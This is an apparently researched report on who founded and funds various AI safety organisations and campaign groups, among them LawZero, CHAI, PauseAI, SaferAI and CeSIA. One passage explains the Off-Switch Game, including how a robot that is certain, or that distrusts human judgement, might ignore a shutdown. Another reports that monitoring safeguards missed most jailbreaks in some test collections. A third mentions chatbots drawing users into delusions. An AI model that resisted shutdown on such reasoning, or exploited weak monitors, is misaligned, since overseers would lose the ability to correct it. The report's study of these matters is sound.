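Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026. That works out at US$20 million a year, far more than 15 researchers cost, so he presumably planned to hire people and rent computing power. By February 2026 LawZero had also won what Hemmadi calls a major grant from the Gates Foundation, and in July the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026).

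The public money took most of a year to arrange. Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The declaration identified research on AI that is safe by design, including LawZero's, as a possible area of cooperation. Five days later Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He said LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, though LawZero could not yet say how much money it was asking for.

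At a conference in Montréal on 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million between them, which is a little over US$200 million. The headline of its English announcement used only a dollar sign. The headline of the German translation, which LawZero (2026) issued the next day, wrongly gave the sum in US dollars, although the text underneath was correct. BetaKit got the currency right but left out "up to", which made the maximum look like a sum already secured.

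The two countries are paying about half each. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives C$150 million for Canada and €100 million for Germany. It converts the German share to more than C$160 million, which would take the total slightly over the ceiling, so the figures are probably rounded. An Agence France-Presse story, Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, also gives €100 million and calls it half.

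LawZero's announcement does not include the length of the funding, a payment schedule or any targets it has to meet. The only known restriction is that the German money will support research and development at LawZero's new German site, according to the German digital ministry. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, so some of the money will presumably go to contractors and equipment. It isn't clear how much, or whether Canada's half must be spent in Canada.

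### Stuart Russell's centre and association

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016, nine years before Bengio started his safety organisation. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where CHAI is based, and he founded it with colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with $5,555,550 over five years and gave another $11.4 million in 2021. The Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity outside the networks, also gave grants.

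CHAI and LawZero both try to make AI safer by keeping it uncertain. LawZero's Scientist AI would be uncertain about how the world works, while CHAI's Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and his Berkeley colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel showed why this might help.

In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 5, because the human knows what the action is worth and will allow it if it is worth 10 but prevent it if it is worth −6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

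The result depends on the robot's doubt and the human's good judgement. A robot that is certain it knows what people want gains nothing by waiting, and one that thinks people often choose badly may do better by ignoring them. This is a weakness in practice because people do often choose badly, and a capable machine would notice. Still, the paper turned a vague worry about machines resisting shutdown into a problem that ordinary computer scientists could work on.

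Russell's ties to the networks were slight, though closer than Bengio's. Before CHAI began, he was on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board and had received one of the research grants funded by Elon Musk's gift. CHAI's ties soon became closer. Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and co-founded a rationalist training organisation, became one of its early research scientists. In 2017 he started the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers with things universities do slowly, such as hiring. CHAI was one of the first groups it helped.

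Under the sorting rule CHAI would be of mixed origin, but it is not a separate nonprofit. It is part of the University of California, which employs its staff and receives its grants. A search of charity registers will therefore miss it, although most counts of "AI safety organisations" will probably include it. Whether university centres are counted affects estimates of how many organisations were founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, because a centre is the easiest kind of organisation for a professor to start. The university already provides an office, a payroll and a legal department.

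The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a separate organisation. Russell became its first president, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, helped to run it. It is a membership nonprofit whose main activity has been an annual conference, first held in Paris in February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit. Its name refers to two research communities that often ignore each other, one concerned with future catastrophes and the other with harms that AI already does.

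The association is harder to call independent than CHAI was. By the time it began, Russell had spent about eight years running a centre that Open Philanthropy launched, and had worked with many people from the movement's core. But he was still a professor with his own research programme, so the association's origins seem mixed. It is unclear who paid for its first year, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that academics start safety organisations with the movement's money.

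### A mathematician's institute

The newest case is an institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to get top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman is a number theorist at the University of Toronto and has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial grant of $10 million, which the funder approved 12 days after first talking to him.

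Coefficient Giving doesn't give the institute's legal form. If the institute becomes part of a university, as CHAI is, it won't be counted as a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving also doesn't mention any earlier ties between Tsimerman and effective altruism or rationalism. The 12 days suggest that he was not a long-standing grantee, although people can know a movement well without having spoken to its main funder. The institute is best treated, for now, as founded outside these networks.

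Mathematicians have plenty to work on. Bengio's guardrail needs proofs that still hold when a system can only approximate its probabilities, which is closer to mathematics than to ordinary software engineering. But such problems are very different from number theory, and a Fields Medalist will not necessarily be good at them. The institute may do more by changing what other mathematicians consider worth working on, much as Leahy hoped to give alignment prestige among machine learning researchers.

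### Why academics so often start on the movement's money

LawZero, CHAI and Tsimerman's institute all started with money from Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name. It provided most of CHAI's launch funding, an unknown share of LawZero's initial funding, and apparently all of Tsimerman's initial grant. This would be expected if professors with no history in the movement still needed its money to start.

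Three cases are very few, though, and other explanations fit them about as well. In 2016 hardly anyone else made multi-million-dollar grants for research on catastrophic risk from AI, so CHAI's choice of funder is better evidence about philanthropy at the time than about Russell. There were more such funders by 2025, including Schmidt Sciences, which helped to pay for LawZero.

The speed of funding decisions probably matters too. Seven months passed between Ottawa's letter of intent and the announcement of the C$300 million, which is a maximum with no public timetable. Tsimerman got his grant approved in 12 days. An academic who wants to hire someone this term will naturally go to a funder that can decide this month, even if a government might eventually pay more.

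Coefficient Giving also sees it as part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist, and has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start them. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the funder recruiting academics who would not otherwise have founded anything. In that case, its early funding does not show that they could not have found another funder.

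All three founders are also unusually eminent. Bengio and Tsimerman have won the top prizes in their fields, and a generation of students had learned AI from Russell's textbook. People like this can get meetings with ministers and billionaires, and they could probably have raised money elsewhere if they had been willing to wait. We can learn little from their experience about a lecturer with a good idea and no prizes, who would have fewer other sources of money and might never get far enough for anyone to write about the attempt.

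Some evidence suggests that donors did not dictate the research. Russell and his colleagues had published on machines that are uncertain about human preferences before CHAI opened, and Bengio published work on guardrails the year before LawZero was founded. Donors can still have a large influence by choosing which professors to support. A donor that funds only people it already agrees with has no need to direct their research, and the cases above do not include the professors whom donors turned down.

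### Does public money end LawZero's dependence?

On size alone, C$300 million from Canada and Germany would seem to make LawZero independent of the effective altruist and rationalist networks, since Bengio could keep the laboratory open even if every donor from their core left. If the two governments pay the full amount, they will have given more than seven times LawZero's launch funding of about C$40 million, and public money will make up about 88% of the two rounds combined. The sum is also larger than Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, US$160 million to a new organisation called Resolution.

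But much depends on how many years the funding would cover, which has not been published. Over five years, C$300 million would be C$60 million a year. Over ten, it would be C$30 million a year, only slightly more than the roughly C$27 million a year that the launch money was meant to cover. That would pay for 200 staff at C$150,000 each, with nothing left for computers, so LawZero would still need large private donations to carry out its plan. This is more likely because the funding is "up to" C$300 million, so the governments may end up paying less.

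Restrictions on funding also matter. Money designated for research in Berlin can't easily fund an experiment in Montréal, and money tied to Canadian data centres can't pay for researchers. A smaller unrestricted grant can be worth more to a laboratory's director than its size suggests, because it covers what governments won't. LawZero still lists Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute among its backers, and they may keep some influence for this reason even if they end up providing a small share of its budget.

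LawZero's governance gives less reason to worry about donor influence. The board and advisory council members it names include two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and a former head of Rolls-Royce. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. None of them made their name in effective altruism or rationalism, and it is hard to see how a donor from those networks could pressure them.

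The bigger risk now probably comes from the governments. Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, but the ministers paying him have different aims. Solomon spoke of strengthening Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, of good jobs and economic growth. His aims and theirs can coexist while LawZero is building a guardrail, but they would be much harder to reconcile if its researchers concluded that Scientist AI was too dangerous to scale up, or that it worked but Canadian companies should not be allowed to sell agents without it.

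Being a nonprofit gives LawZero only limited protection here. No shareholders can demand a profit, but a government can decline to renew a grant, and the minister who promised it can be replaced after an election. Donors from the core would then be an advantage, because Coefficient Giving and Tallinn are unlikely to withdraw over a finding that is bad for the Canadian economy. LawZero is safest with several large funders who want different things, and the public money brings it closer to that than it was in June 2025.

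## Which campaign groups began outside these networks?

A campaign group costs far less to start than a laboratory like LawZero, so its founder has less need for a famous name or a rich donor. A high-school student in California founded Encode, a Dutch software entrepreneur founded PauseAI, and a young businessman in Quebec founded the Human Line Project. None of these founders had a known role in effective altruism or the rationalist community beforehand. ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, is harder to classify because it grew out of Conjecture, the company Connor Leahy started after EleutherAI.

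### Encode's move from bail to advanced AI

In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied on software to assess defendants. Sneha Revanur had read about racial bias in such software and, at 15, volunteered for the campaign against the measure. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* reports that she noticed how few young people were involved, rallied her peers and worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. Voters rejected the measure. The students' contribution is hard to judge because the bail industry, which stood to lose its business, had forced the vote and spent millions on it.

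The same article says the victory inspired Revanur and her friends to found Encode Justice, as the group was then called, but *Sneha Revanur*, a biography on Encode's website, dates the founding to July 2020, four months before the vote. Neither account involves effective altruists or rationalists, so Encode counts as founded outside their networks. An earlier biography from Encode lists a summer fellowship at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington nonprofit that works on AI and civil rights.

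Encode's focus has changed a great deal. Revanur's early personal page, *About Me*, described a movement against bias, discrimination and surveillance, and gave criminal justice as her main interest. In 2021 she told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'An uprising'*, that her generation needed an uprising for "algorithmic justice". Encode's current biography of her omits the bail campaign and says she acted because advocacy would matter more as AI became more important.

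In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Another sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later signed SB 53, a milder transparency law that Encode also co-sponsored.

It is less clear whether Encode's funders changed too. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile that accuses the group of wanting to censor AI, names Omidyar Network as the first funder. InfluenceWatch had little reason to invent that, and Omidyar has no particular tie to effective altruism. If donors worried about catastrophe arrived later, they may have drawn Encode towards the subject or come because Encode had already moved. Only grant records with dates could settle this, and ChatGPT's release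 might explain the move without any influence from donors.

### PauseAI and its American branch

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a small software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had already thought about AI safety for about seven years, but as an interesting problem for someone else to solve. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he says this changed around the release of GPT-4, when he cried every few days for about two months. *Safety First*, a 2023 WIRED profile, also mentions ChatGPT and the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

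Meindertsma wanted more than the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter. He asked developers to stop training the largest models until they could prove them safe, though he admitted that he did not know exactly how to define a provably safe system or whether anyone could build one. He told people who found this too vague that governments can end a pause whenever they like, while creating a superhuman machine is irreversible.

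PauseAI's first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Five people attended, according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), though Meindertsma remembers seven. A year later, the group's largest protest had drawn only about 20 people, many of them software engineers. In May 2024 it organised protests in thirteen countries (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*). A London march in February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and hundreds marched there again that autumn (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

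PauseAI now has groups in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that 681 people signed up to volunteer in one week of September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Signing up takes only a minute, so many of them may never do more than that.

Meindertsma is not known to have held any position in either network before he started PauseAI. He later wrote an article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks. They shared it on the effective altruists' forum. PauseAI's *About Us* page lists Barten as a board member, but he probably joined the board after the founding. PauseAI was therefore founded outside the two networks, although they had promoted its central idea, that advanced AI could cause human extinction, for years.

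PauseAI has had very little money. By June 2026 it had run on less than $600,000 in total, according to its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and Matilda da Rui, who works for the group, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says PauseAI had raised $715,000 by December 2025. Both figures could be right if one is money received and the other money spent. The difference would cover between four and five months at the $300,000 a year the group says it needs to survive, which is close to the four months of funding it had left in June. The figures would no longer match if PauseAI received donations in 2026. It is not clear who gave the group its first money.

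*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that donors have badly neglected groups like this one. Vael Gates founded such a group and so is not a neutral source, but PauseAI's accounts are consistent with this claim.

PauseAI's British chapter wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it. Sixty policymakers signed the letter. A couple of months later, da Rui and Fournes note, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

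PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and three employees. It spends much of its effort on getting volunteers to meet the staff of their members of Congress. Its founder, Holly Elmore, had organised effective altruists at Harvard and then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement. PauseAI US therefore belongs with the groups that came out of effective altruism, even though Elmore has since become one of the harshest critics of safety advocates who cooperate with AI companies. The two PauseAIs have to be classified separately in any count of groups founded outside these networks, which is easy to miss because they share a name and a cause.

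### ControlAI's debt to Conjecture

ControlAI mainly briefs politicians and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It started in London in 2023 and, according to Longterm Wiki, emerged from Conjecture, where its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, according to his Wikipedia article.

Conjecture was closer to the networks than EleutherAI had been. Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched it in April 2022 and announced it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In the announcement, Conjecture listed its investors, who included Sam Bankman-Fried and several people from the technology industry, such as Nat Friedman and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe.

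It seems fairer to label ControlAI as mixed in origin than to place it in the core. Miotti's job at Conjecture would put it in the core if Conjecture counted as a rationalist organisation, but Conjecture was a for-profit company, and most of the investors it named were not effective altruists. ControlAI's early funding doesn't settle the question, since Longterm Wiki lists no disclosed major donors.

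According to the same site, ControlAI has briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of over 100 British parliamentarians for binding regulation. That is about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses of Parliament, which is a lot for a small group. But this support had not produced a law by early 2026, when Transformer described Britain as lacking even the most basic AI regulation.

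### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in Quebec in 2025, after a chatbot drew one of his relatives into a delusion that put them in hospital. The project collects accounts of psychological harm from chatbot users and their relatives. Brisson has no known earlier tie to effective altruism or rationalism. It is unclear who has funded the project.

The project counts as AI safety only in the broad sense, because it deals with harm to individuals rather than catastrophe. Its main achievement has been bringing these cases to journalists' attention. The accounts can show that such cases happen, but not how common they are. They also can't easily show whether a chatbot caused an illness or worsened one that had already begun, since people contact the project only after something has gone wrong.

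### Does AI safety need a crowd?

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the political advocacy group Humans First, thinks the safety movement should recruit people like those who write to the Human Line Project. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that the people AI hurts most directly will fight hardest. He also expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, so he thinks organised groups will shape the law and safety advocates will lose out if they stay away.

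Da Rui and Fournes use an imagined case to explain how public support might sway a politician. An expert from ControlAI convinces a member of the European Parliament that the danger is real, but she does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and no voter has written to her about it. A thousand emails from constituents would make it safer for her to act, even though they would not improve the expert's argument. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in the parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

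In autumn 2026 the American pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sudden rise, according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants to reach these voters through what already worries them, such as their children, their jobs or a data centre near the local school.

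Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this could do the movement more harm than good. He told Transformer that its best assets are credible experts and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. He also fears that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will stop campaigning about extinction. Legislators could then satisfy it with a child safety law or a halt to new data centres, without regulating the most powerful models.

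PauseAI's experience gives Leicht some support. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Da Rui and Fournes hope to prevent drift with rules. Every national chapter adopts the same core documents, and the central organisation can take away its right to use the name, but these rules can't change what members care about.

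Da Rui and Fournes also report that people who came to the February march in London because of AI's present harms ended up backing a pause of their own accord. McCoy would predict this, but the report comes from the march's organisers. They had planned it with Pull the Plug, a group founded a month earlier whose members have since disrupted industry dinners. PauseAI promises not to ally with groups whose tactics undermine its aims, but that promise will be harder to keep as it needs more partners.

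A narrow demand can attract outsiders too. In *Stop AI march*, the novelist Robin Sloan explains that he joined a march in San Francisco because it made a concrete demand, that the head of every major AI company commit to a pause if all the others do the same. He would not have joined a march against AI in general. But the demand seems to attract few people. Transformer estimated that a protest by the same campaign in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

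Another commenter on the PauseAI essay relayed a worry about regulatory capture, in which AI companies take over the regulation a movement wins and use it to entrench themselves. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to control the American railways and which many historians think came to serve them. This danger is real, but quiet lobbying by experts can lead to the same result, so it is a stronger reason to draft laws carefully than to keep the public out.

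The worry about conduct became more pressing on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, as did Stop AI, a separate group known for direct action against OpenAI (Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026)). Transformer's article argues that the safety community alarmed people before giving them anything useful to do, and that political organising offers them an outlet. It cites the climate movement, which grew huge without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate campaigners rarely warn that everyone may be dead within a few years.

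Sherman had lost his job at the Center for AI Safety, about two weeks after it hired him, over a clip in which he talked of burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words. In the comments on the PauseAI essay, Dave Kasten accused Elmore of vicious personal attacks on him and other people in AI safety, and said he would give her organisation nothing while she was there. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, replied that people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise, and that it is worth confronting them with the view that their work is wrong.

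None of this shows that ordinary people would coarsen the movement, because the arrested man had written about extinction, Sherman says extinction is his main concern, and Elmore came from effective altruism. The public's reaction to the attack is better evidence for Leicht's side. Strangers on Instagram, many using their full names, cheered the attack and asked how to pay the suspect's bail. A mass movement would have to take in some of these people and persuade them that violence is wrong. Da Rui and Fournes say newcomers already arrive faster than PauseAI can absorb them.

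## Who founded Europe's AI safety and governance organisations?

In Europe, an organisation's nationality is a poor guide to whether it is independent of effective altruism, whose main centres are in Oxford and California. The French groups SaferAI and CeSIA both grew out of a student association with close ties to the movement. The Future Society, a think tank active in Brussels, had no known ties to it at its founding, but began in the United States. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is an intermediate case.

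Much of these organisations' work concerns the AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, and its accompanying code of practice. The code is voluntary and sets out how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can meet the law's requirements. Close to a thousand people took part in drafting it, so having contributed does not in itself indicate much influence.

### A think tank that began at Harvard

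Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014 and started its AI Initiative a year later, according to Tufts Global Leadership. He came from industry, where he had been regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, an aerospace and defence company, and he had ten years' experience working in emerging markets such as India (Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard's *Nicolas Miailhe*). He ran The Future Society until December 2023 and then co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models (Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe*).

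Miailhe had no known role in effective altruism or the rationalist community before 2014, so The Future Society counts as founded outside those networks. It would count as mixed if one of his co-founders turned out to have had such a role. It is unclear who funded the organisation's first two years.

Donors from the effective altruist and rationalist networks have since supported The Future Society. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, lists $97,000 for it in 2024 and $336,000 in 2025. For 2026, the fund lists $42,000 from Tallinn and $277,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Coefficient Giving's work. These amounts total about $750,000 over three years, excluding another $150,000 that the fund records separately.

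In its profile on Idealist, a jobs site for nonprofits, The Future Society calls itself independent and says its mission is to "align artificial intelligence through better governance". It can take Tallinn's money and still be independent of governments and AI companies, and its founding certainly did not depend on him. But "align" is a term from the effective altruist and rationalist core, and someone who read only the mission statement and the recent grants would probably assume, wrongly, that the organisation came from those networks.

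The Future Society mostly advises officials and brings them together with experts. For example, it helped run the expert consultation before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. CeSIA says the consultation's final report cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times.

### Cambridge's second centre

When Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre in December 2015, it already had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which worked on related questions. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn had founded CSER in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who was running CSER at the time, wrote that the proposal for the new centre had been "developed at CSER", but that the centre would stand alone and work closely with CSER. His announcement began by praising a guide to AI risk careers from the effective altruists at 80,000 Hours.

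Price became the Leverhulme Centre's director and led it with Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge. Nick Bostrom led its branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. The centre has mixed origins because Bostrom was central to the effective altruist and rationalist networks, Russell had slight ties to them, and Ghahramani and Shanahan had no known ties.

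Mixed origin still seems the best description, even if the head of a branch does not count as a founder. The label would then depend on Price, and on whether CSER belonged to the core. Tallinn helped to found CSER, but so did Rees, who had published a book about threats to humanity's survival in 2003, before effective altruism existed.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence got its first money entirely from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity endowed by the soap maker William Lever, gave £10 million over ten years for work at four universities, a grant that CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* calls unprecedented. Part of the work went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names as a partner. Outside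 money was therefore helping to fund the core of those networks, as it did with Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

The centre opened in 2016 with a wide range of projects. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists research on value alignment (a central topic of narrow AI safety), the regulation of autonomous weapons, and responsible innovation. Another project, on kinds of intelligence, led to the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents attempted tasks that psychologists had designed for animals. The contest addressed how to tell whether a system has a general ability or has just learned the test, which is also a problem for safety researchers, though the contest was not really about catastrophe.

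Like Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Leverhulme Centre is part of a university, not an independent nonprofit. It is also not fully separate from CSER, since the two jointly run a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Tallinn gave the programme $280,000 in 2024.

### A student association and the two groups that came out of it

EffiSciences, a French nonprofit, began in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards the century's most serious problems. It chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Its AI safety unit taught courses at leading French universities and ran ML4Good, a ten-day residential bootcamp.

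*Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, does not present the association as an effective altruist group, but it had close links to the movement. Jérémy Andréoletti says in his profile on the movement's forum that he co-founded EffiSciences and helped start an effective altruism group at the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris university. Florent Berthet, who became EffiSciences' executive director, had co-founded and run EA France. The bootcamp borrowed much of its technical material from a course at Redwood Research.

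Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, gave EffiSciences an early grant of $9,600. It described EffiSciences as a university student group and categorised the grant as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It made a second grant of $205,000 in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences*. By that summer, the association had four employees and about 20 volunteers.

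The bootcamps were a cheap way to recruit. Dana and colleagues counted 16 of the 36 participants in the first two French camps as highly involved in AI safety afterwards. At about €900 per participant, that is roughly €2,000 per recruit. The association made these judgements itself and counted people as highly involved for activities such as taking further courses and writing blog posts, so the cost of getting someone into a job was higher. Its university course recruited fewer people, partly because students who wanted a safety internship in France could not find one, and the obvious remedy was to start organisations there.

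#### SaferAI

Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, started SaferAI in 2023. He had spent a year on a language-model start-up in 2021, according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos*. SaferAI works on risk management, the procedures a company uses to identify dangers, decide how much risk to accept and check that it stays within that limit. Aviation and other industries have done this for decades.

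SaferAI's staff have looser ties to the movement than its founder does. A funding page on Manifund, a website where donors publicly discuss and finance projects, lists a head of research who had been a managing vice-president at the consultancy Gartner, a head of policy who had spent five years at the OECD, and a head of standards who had been an engineer in aviation. According to the page, Campos was not drawing a salary and lived on other grants.

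Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wrote there that he would give SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to distribute. He said he had no significant relationship with the team beyond chatting with Campos at conferences about twice a year. He also worried that SaferAI was growing quickly under inexperienced leaders.

SaferAI is less open about its funders. According to the same page, it cannot publish a full list but has several institutional and private funders "from the wider AI safety space". Tallinn is one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $95,000 for SaferAI in 2024 and at least $200,000 in 2025. Without the full list, outsiders cannot tell what share of its budget comes from the networks or who paid for its first year.

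Its best-known work is a set of ratings of AI companies' risk management. Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that Musk's company xAI came last in the first edition. Campos wanted the ratings to set a clear standard for companies. They are useful because few other people were comparing companies this way, but an outsider can mostly rate only what a company publishes. A firm that published a good document and ignored it would therefore score better than one with careful private procedures.

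SaferAI also advises the industry it rates. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. This work does not necessarily distort SaferAI's ratings, but it is a more direct conflict of interest than its relations with Tallinn, who does not sell AI models.

#### CeSIA

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is easier to trace because it has described its own origins. It wrote on its Manifund funding page that EffiSciences established it in May 2024, although its later announcement gives March. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had led EffiSciences' AI safety unit. Berthet, who came to run operations, and Manuel Bimich were also from EffiSciences. Alexandre Variengien, the first head of research, had interned at Redwood and written his master's thesis at Conjecture. The scientific director,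 Vincent Corruble, was an associate professor at Sorbonne University who often visited Russell's centre at Berkeley.

The founders planned to spend $338,000 in the first year, including $212,000 on salaries, and had raised $150,000 when they published the plan. In its later announcement, CeSIA thanked Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both came out of effective altruism, as well as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new Swedish foundation that it did not name. Most of these funders are connected with the movement, though the Swedish foundation may not be.

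CeSIA started with teaching, technical research, policy work and public outreach. On the funding page, the AI researcher Neel Nanda asked whether that was too much for a small new organisation. Berthet replied that CeSIA had more than 15 dedicated volunteers and could drop whatever worked least well. CeSIA had eight employees by the time it was announced. In his CV, Segerie (2026) describes a team of seven working on French, European and international policy, and the bootcamps were to get their own organisation.

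CeSIA's technical work included BELLS, a test of the monitoring software that companies put around a language model to catch misuse. Researchers usually test the model itself. CeSIA's team ran several of these safeguards on different collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's rules. Each safeguard caught fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one collection. This figure describes each safeguard's worst result, not its average performance, but people who want to misuse a model will look for those weaknesses.

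Segerie says that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of the code of practice and that the final draft included some of its recommendations word for word, though other participants may have proposed the same things. CeSIA also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was signed by twelve Nobel laureates and asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do.

#### Do the French groups belong to the core?

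CeSIA was founded within effective altruist networks. Its parent association had close ties to effective altruism, one member of its founding team had run the movement's national organisation, and another had worked at Redwood. Treating Corruble as a full founder would technically make CeSIA's origins mixed, but his part-time post does not outweigh these ties. CeSIA still recruits from the movement. Its job advertisement for spring 2026, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

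SaferAI probably belongs to the core as well, because its founder had co-founded EffiSciences. The case is weaker, since it depends on counting EffiSciences as one of the movement's organisations. Open Philanthropy classified its support for EffiSciences as community-building, which suggests that it saw the group as more than an ordinary student association. If EffiSciences was only that, SaferAI could be classed as mixed.

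SaferAI and CeSIA are also less separate than they look. Campos helped to write EffiSciences' account of its safety unit, and CeSIA lists him as an adviser. If both groups gave an official the same recommendation, their agreement could reflect this shared history rather than independent judgement.

### Norway and the Netherlands

The best-documented founder of a Dutch safety group is PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, who came from outside the effective altruist and rationalist networks. PauseAI's funding, however, no longer comes from outside them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists about $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz for PauseAI's global organisation in 2026, roughly twice what the group had reportedly raised in total before then.

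The fund also lists $199,000 in 2024 for Langsikt, a Norwegian centre for long-term policy, and $29,000 in 2024 and at least $681,000 in 2026 for the Legal Safety Lab, a Dutch foundation. These grants don't show who founded either organisation, so neither can be classified.

### What other European money can pay for

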